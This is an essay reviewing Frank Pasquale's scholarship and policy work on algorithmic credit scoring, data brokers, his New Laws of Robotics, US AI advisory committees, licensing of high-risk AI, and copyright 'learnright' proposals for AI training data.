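As Citron and Pasquale recounted, the FTC had already brought a similar case in 2008, when it sued the card provider CompuCredit over a scoring model that penalized customers for certain purchases, including personal counseling. The agency relied on its power over unfair practices, and its case was based partly on CompuCredit's failure to disclose the model. Pasquale's dilemma shows why a warning in the small print would not have been enough.

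#### Too complex to regulate

Pasquale expected some companies to say that nobody could explain their software's decisions. Machine learning finds its own patterns in data, and a company might argue that we can't expect to trace an algorithm's decision when we can't trace a person's decision to eat a slice of cake through all the neurons involved. Pasquale was suspicious of this argument because it led so conveniently to deregulation.

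He replied that regulators can control a system without understanding every calculation. They can demand to know what data went into it and forbid some kinds, such as health data. These rules would deal with the counseling case directly, but they are less effective against what he called big data proxies. Software with no access to a counselor's bill might still infer the visits from a phone's location. Regulators would therefore have to test the results as well as check the inputs, as he and Citron had proposed in 2014.

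He also suggested making explanation a condition of government support. Banks depend on public licenses and privileges, and lawmakers could deny some of these to a bank that could not tell customers how it decided on their applications, including what data and algorithms it used. The bank could choose a simpler model or go without the privilege. This is a strong answer to the claim that explanation is impossible, because it makes the lender bear the consequences of its choice of model. But some borrowers may bear them too. If a complex model is better at finding good risks among people with little credit history, a simpler one will turn some of them away.

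#### Data brokers

Much of the information Pasquale worried about came from data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they usually don't deal with directly. One advocacy group estimated that there were about 4,000 of them. They sold lists, typically for a few cents a name, of people with AIDS or dementia, victims of sexual assault, and consumers who were easy to fool.

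Brokers could sell lists with errors because a marketer can make money from a list if enough of the names are right. But a mistake can seriously harm the person it concerns. Pasquale told the committee about an Arkansas woman whom a broker had wrongly listed as a methamphetamine dealer. She learned of the error only when she was turned down for a job, and took years to clear her name.

He wanted Congress to make data brokers register with the FTC and to let people ask for immediate notice when a broker put them on a sensitive list. They could then correct mistakes, and sue for defamation if the broker refused to cooperate. He also proposed extending two laws. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, gives patients access to their doctors' records but does not cover health profiles that brokers assemble from other sources. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see and correct their credit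 files, and he thought the same right should apply to any company that sells sensitive personal information.

Congress has not created a national register of data brokers. Vermont passed a law in 2018 requiring them to register with the state, and California followed in 2019.

#### Whether fintech was the answer

Pasquale spent much of his testimony on a proposal to give fintech companies national bank charters. He feared the charters would let lenders escape state laws, including bans on payday lending that covered 90 million people. He said federal agencies had overridden state consumer protections before the 2008 crisis without the staff to replace those protections. Turner called the charter a step in the right direction because online lenders otherwise had to find a partner bank or get licensed state by state. Pasquale was more open to letting companies test products under supervision,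 since pilot programs had worked well in health care.

His second-wave questions were about whether people needed the new loans in the first place, an issue outside the scope of any audit of a lending algorithm. He said that if people had to borrow online to cover next month's utility bill, perhaps the answer was better pay. He also thought banking at post offices would do far more than fintech for people without bank accounts.

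On November 29, 2017, Pasquale testified again, before two House subcommittees, at a hearing on how companies' use of data and algorithms affects consumers. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Algorithms* (2018), the hearing record, lists him as one of six witnesses. Representative Doris Matsui of California added his Senate testimony to the record. Robert Latta, one of the two chairs, asked in his opening statement whether privacy notices help consumers or, as some scholars believe, are only there for the lawyers. The same doubt applies to Pasquale's plan for data brokers, although he had tried to address it by limiting the notices to sensitive lists.

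### Explaining credit decisions in 2026

The American rule closest to Pasquale's position predates all of this work. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, people who are refused credit are entitled to the main reasons, and those reasons must match the factors the lender actually scored. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance, said in a circular that lenders must meet this requirement even if their technology is too complicated to understand. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and still applies in 2026.

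The act requires much less disclosure than Pasquale wanted. A lender must name the factors that counted against an applicant, but it need not explain how or why they did, and it can keep its formula secret. Enforcement may also be weak. In 2014 Citron and Pasquale found few lawsuits under the act, and thought this was because a case usually cost more than the borrower could hope to win.

### Law and political economy

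Pasquale's interest in the economics behind these systems also led him to work with scholars outside technology law. With the law professors Jennifer Taub and Martha McCluskey, he co-founded the Association for the Promotion of Political Economy and Law, which studies how legal rules shape markets and distribute power within them. In 2017, he cited Taub's book on the mortgage crisis, *Other People's Houses*, when he argued to the Senate that innovation is not good in itself, since the investments at the center of the crisis had also been innovative.

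## Professional work, federal advice and the move to Cornell

*The Black Box Society* mainly criticized what companies had already done. Pasquale told Joseph in an interview for the magazine *Commonweal* that the book's readers had convinced him that criticism was not enough and that people also needed "a compelling story about the kind of future we want." He tried to provide one in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), which the Association of American Publishers shortlisted for a PROSE award, its prize for scholarly books. In the same year he co-edited *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* with Markus Dubber, a law professor, and Sunit Das, a neurosurgeon, both at the University of Toronto.

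The title refers to Isaac Asimov, whose 1942 story "Runaround" gave fictional robots three laws: do not harm people, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. In an excerpt from the book, Pasquale, in *The New Laws of Robotics*, argued that Asimov's laws are hard to apply. Self-driving cars could prevent thousands of deaths a year and also put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work, and it is unclear whether Asimov would count a lost job as harm. Pasquale addressed his own laws to the people who build robots. Under them, robotic systems and AI:

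1. should complement professionals, not replace them;
2. should not counterfeit humanity;
3. should not intensify zero-sum arms races;
4. must always indicate the identity of their creator(s), controller(s), and owner(s).

The first law does not protect every job. Pasquale was happy for robots to cut meat, and thought machines should take over dangerous or degrading work if the people who did it got fair pay and help finding other work. But he used "profession" broadly, to include many unionized workers as well as doctors and lawyers, and he wanted to extend professional standing to undervalued work such as home health care.

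He compared breaking the second law to counterfeiting money. Enough fake notes make real ones worth less, and he thought machines that imitate emotion would similarly devalue human relationships. He did not object to a talking toy dragon that a child understands to be a toy.

### A prescription checked by software

One of the book's medical examples is software that monitors patients' conditions and prescriptions and warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. It should be "neither overbearing nor merely a quiescent watcher," a phrase Squitieri quotes in *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, a review of the book. Constant warnings burden doctors and nurses, but software that rarely interrupts will miss problems. Pasquale therefore wanted the doctors, nurses and pharmacists who use the software to keep criticizing and adjusting it.

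Suppose the software warns that a new blood thinner may react badly with another of a patient's drugs. Under the first law, the doctor decides, since she may know the patient stopped taking the other drug last month. Under the second, an automated message to the patient must not appear to come from a nurse. The third would discourage the hospital and the insurer from buying rival software to argue over whether the drug is necessary, because both would spend more and the patient would gain nothing. Under the fourth, the doctor would know who controls the software, which matters if its owner also sells a competing blood thinner.

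Pasquale also wanted who pays for mistakes to depend on whether AI helps professionals or replaces them. According to Chappe, in *A World Ruled by Persons, Not Machines* (2021), Pasquale favored strict liability for AI that replaces human workers, so a developer would have to compensate an injured patient even if nobody had been careless. This would give companies a financial reason to keep the doctor, but they might do so mainly to have someone to blame. *Book Reviews*, an academic review of the book, warns that AI-aided medicine leaves the legal risk with medical professionals while taking away much of their autonomy.

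### The cost of keeping professionals

Professionals are expensive, and rules that protect them may keep them expensive. In *The Future of the Professions*, Susskind (2018) described two possible futures. In the first, professionals use technology to do their traditional work more efficiently. In the second, machines gradually take over the work, either alone or with people quite unlike today's doctors and lawyers. Richard Susskind had already made the case for the second future in a book with his son Daniel. Pasquale reviewed that book in *Automating the Professions*, for the Los Angeles Review of Books, and complained that the Susskinds treated cost-cutting as an argument that overrides all others.

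In the interview *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, Pasquale and Vaheesan discussed the common charge that professions are "anticompetitive guilds." Pasquale accepted part of this criticism, saying that a teacher who opposed educational AI just to keep a salary would have no better case than horse-and-buggy drivers had against cars. But he thought the usual remedy, weakening the professions, would make all workers equally insecure. He preferred to ask how a nurse could get something like a professor's job security.

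Pasquale's reply on cost was that one person's expense is another's income. Economists use the term "cost disease" for a problem in services such as nursing and teaching. Productivity in these services grows slowly, but wages have to keep up with those in other industries, so the services become relatively more expensive. In a 2018 talk, *From Cost Disease To Cost Cure*, Pasquale argued that such services may benefit an automated economy instead of burdening it. The book adds that doctors and teachers are customers too. If an app replaces Pasquale's dermatologist, Pasquale has more money to spend, but the dermatologist has less to spend on whatever Pasquale sells.

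This is a reasonable answer to the fear that health care and education are dragging down the economy, but it does not help a patient who cannot afford a dermatologist. The book relies on public money to help such patients. Chappe says the book generally supports modern monetary theory, a disputed view that inflation, rather than the deficit, limits what a government with its own currency can spend. Chappe admired the book but warned that inflation and debt might prevent spending on the scale it needs.

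Pasquale had a separate reply for law, where cheap software could help people who cannot afford a lawyer. According to a summary on Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, he argued that services like LegalZoom are only a small part of legal automation, and that much of the rest is for wealthy clients and does nothing for poorer ones. This argument is weaker now that general-purpose chatbots can draft a letter to a landlord for free.

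Squitieri was more concerned about who would enforce the laws. Pasquale objected to giving a few distant programmers control over decisions that local professionals used to make, yet he seemed to want federal regulators to prevent it. Squitieri saw the same danger in both kinds of centralization. A regulator in Washington might consider coal mining degrading, while officials in West Virginia would know that some miners find it fulfilling. Squitieri thought the states should take the lead because they already license doctors and lawyers. This is a good objection to Pasquale's choice of regulator, but not to the laws themselves.

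### Ability and responsibility

Some of Pasquale's arguments assume that AI is worse than professionals at their work. In the 2020 interview with Vaheesan, he said that no AI was "anywhere near the competence of the median teacher." In a talk in Taiwan that year, Pasquale (2020) said the key to medical AI "for the foreseeable future" was technology that complements professionals. His book gave the example of software that finds polyps but misses any abnormality it was not trained to detect.

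The models of 2026 have weakened these premises. One general-purpose system can now explain most school subjects, answer a student's follow-up questions and mark an essay without separate training for each task.

Confident predictions about replacing professionals have a poor record too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who reviewed Pasquale's book in *Humanizing Automation* (2021), answered that radiologists do much more than search for tumors. Hospitals still employ radiologists well after Hinton's deadline, which supports Shneiderman's point but does not show whether they read scans better than deep learning does.

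Other arguments in the book are about responsibility, and they hold even as AI becomes more capable. If software marks a test unfairly, a student can ask the teacher to review it. Pasquale told Joseph that an AI judge would lack legitimacy because it could not understand what a punishment does to someone. He also valued professions because they spread power. Only a few companies have the money and data to build a robot doctor, so they would gain great influence over medicine. Many smaller developers, however, could build tools for human doctors.

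The need for a responsible person supports the fourth law better than the first. Strict liability, which Pasquale himself proposes, can make a company answer for its software without requiring a professional to do the work. To justify the first law, he has to show that someone who can be held responsible should also make the decision. That is harder to show if doctors who overrule the software usually make things worse. His argument about power does not have this problem, since a very good robot doctor would give its owner even more influence.

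Pasquale also applied the fourth law to AI that escapes human control. He accepted that such accidents might be unavoidable, but thought making someone responsible for every system would discourage projects "just as dangerous as unregulated bioengineering of viruses." Developers would have to record what influenced their code and limit how it could change. He told Joseph that in his vision of the future "we never get truly autonomous AI," because people responsible for each system could check its actions. But someone reckless enough to release a dangerous system may also ignore the rule.

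He was just as worried about autonomous weapons, the main subject of the third law. He thought growing investment in them could end only in slaughter or in an order kept by machines that intimidate people. The review in *Book Reviews* called the chapter on war the book's least developed and argued that armies preparing for the next war would respond only to arguments about their immediate interests.

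### Advising the government

From 2014 to 2016, Pasquale served on the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, a group of researchers supported by the National Science Foundation. He and other members later published a short guide for scientists, "Ten Simple Rules for Responsible Big Data Research." One of his coauthors, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, went on to lead the White House's work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

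Pasquale next served on the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), which advises the US health department on health data and privacy. He was a member from 2019 to 2021 and chaired its subcommittee on privacy, confidentiality and security. In September 2020 the subcommittee held a hearing on collecting and using data during a public health emergency. In his book published that autumn, Pasquale wrote that public health surveillance could be valuable if it sped up contact tracing, but that the same technology became oppressive when it ranked everyone all the time.

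In 2022 he joined the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), set up under a 2020 law to advise the president on AI. When the committee issued its first annual report in April 2023, he and three other members added their own statement in *Member Perspective* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023). The other three were Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society; Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of the company Vera; and Amanda Ballantyne, who directed the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions.

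The four supported many of the report's recommendations but thought they dealt mostly with immediate needs. The report only referred to the blueprint, which the White House had published in October 2022, and they wanted the committee to base its work on a framework of rights like it. They reasoned that technology changes constantly, so advice needs a foundation in values that do not change with it. They also thought Congress should pass laws to address the concentration of money, data and talent in AI companies, beginning with data privacy.

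They also said that the report paid too little attention to AI in criminal justice and that the committee had not yet convened its required law enforcement subcommittee. The four wanted more protection for low-wage workers hired, monitored and fired by software, and a study of humanlike AI in areas such as care work and education. This last request echoed Pasquale's second law.

That September the same four members presented a second paper, *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023). It concerned the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the committee wanted at least three federal agencies to test. The paper was explicitly not a committee recommendation.

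The framework directs organizations to manage their risks but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Haven and colleagues pointed out that a government agency using it would have to set its own limit. They argued that protecting civil rights had to guide that choice, because these rights have been part of American citizenship since the Civil Rights Act of 1866. Under the framework, organizations should stop using a system if its risks are unacceptable, so an agency that followed their advice might have to suspend a system that threatened civil rights. Their argument was more practical than the April statement, and showed that an agency could follow the framework carefully without settling the most important question, which was how much risk to accept.

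The blueprint was never binding. It disappeared from the White House website when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that July his administration called in its AI Action Plan for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework. Congress created NAIAC by statute, so abolishing it would take another law, but a president can ignore its advice.

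### Licensing AI before release

Alongside his post at Cornell, Pasquale co-edits the *Journal of Cross-Disciplinary Research in Computational Law* and is a partner investigator at the Australian center on automated decision-making, according to the center's profile of him. Much of his recent writing is about what AI companies should have to do before they release a product or train a model.

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposed that high-risk AI should be unlawful until its developer shows otherwise. To get a license, a developer would have to show that its system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, suitable for its purpose and open to correction. The paper took its definition of high risk from the European Union's draft AI Act, which covered uses such as hiring, education and policing. Pasquale and Gianclaudio Malgieri, a data protection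 scholar at Leiden University in the Netherlands, had made a similar proposal in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022).

Citron and Pasquale had already suggested in 2014 that some scoring systems be licensed. The newer proposal covers more kinds of AI and puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also deals with systems that are transparent but still harmful. For example, the agency could refuse a license to a lender that openly used marriage counseling records.

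Malgieri and Pasquale argued that regulators often act too late. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale thought both decisions were justified, but people had come to depend on the services and many were distressed to lose them. Checking the systems before release could have avoided a choice between two harms. The example only partly supports their argument, because a licensing agency might not have known how attached people would become to a chatbot until many had used it.

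The two expected several objections, including these:

- **Burden on small companies.** The agency could start with the largest companies, for example with systems that affect more than a million people. But a start-up that scores students can also do serious harm, so they did not want to exempt small companies altogether.
- **Cost to the government.** License fees could fund the agency, as drug companies' fees help to fund the Food and Drug Administration.
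- **Free speech.** They compared a license to a parade permit, which balances the marchers' rights against public safety. They admitted that American courts might be less receptive than European ones.

General-purpose models are a harder case. An agency can test hiring software on job applications, but a developer cannot prove in advance that a chatbot will be suitable for everything people might ask it to do. Licensing each use would be more practical, though it would shift much of the burden from the developer to the businesses that use the model.

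### Paying for training data

Pasquale has also returned to copyright, one of his first subjects. In *Consent and Compensation* (2024), he and Haochen Sun, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argued that generative AI was undermining the writers and artists whose work it needs. They proposed that AI companies remove works from their databases if the owners object and document an infringement. They also proposed a levy on AI companies to pay owners who did not object but whose work the companies had used without a license.

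The next year he took a different approach with Thomas Malone, a management professor at MIT, and Andrew Ting. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) proposed a new right, the "learnright," under which AI companies would need a license to train on someone's work. The paper contrasted this plan with earlier proposals for levies, including Pasquale's own. Current lawsuits, by contrast, depend largely on whether training is fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission.

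The case for this depends on AI's ability to learn at a scale and speed that people can't match. Copyright lets anyone learn from a book without the author's permission. In *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.'*, Malone and Pasquale (2026) argued that this worked because human learning is limited. Nobody can memorize thousands of artists' works and instantly produce variations on them, but AI can, and its output competes with the originals.

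Malone and Pasquale wanted the market to set the price. Creators could negotiate through brokers or a clearinghouse like ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters. To enforce the right, auditors would inspect records of what each company used for training, similar to the qualified transparency Pasquale had proposed for search engines. Employees who reported unauthorized use could receive rewards, and companies that broke the rules would pay penalties on top of the license fees.

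The audits would cover only what went into a model, which is sensible because it is very difficult to trace a particular paragraph or picture back to the works that influenced it. But this also makes the value of any one work hard to judge, and a novelist whose book is one of millions may not get much for it. The newer plan is also less generous in one respect, because creators would have to opt in to protect their work, while the 2024 levy would have paid them even if they did nothing.

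*ARTificial*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that copyright is the wrong place to look for a solution, though it does not respond to Pasquale. It warns against treating everything unethical about generative AI as illegal, and considers the technology's effects on labor and innovation as well as on artists' rights. The effect on labor is a difficulty for the learnright, because an illustrator who loses her clients to an image generator might receive a share of the license fees, but that would not replace a career.
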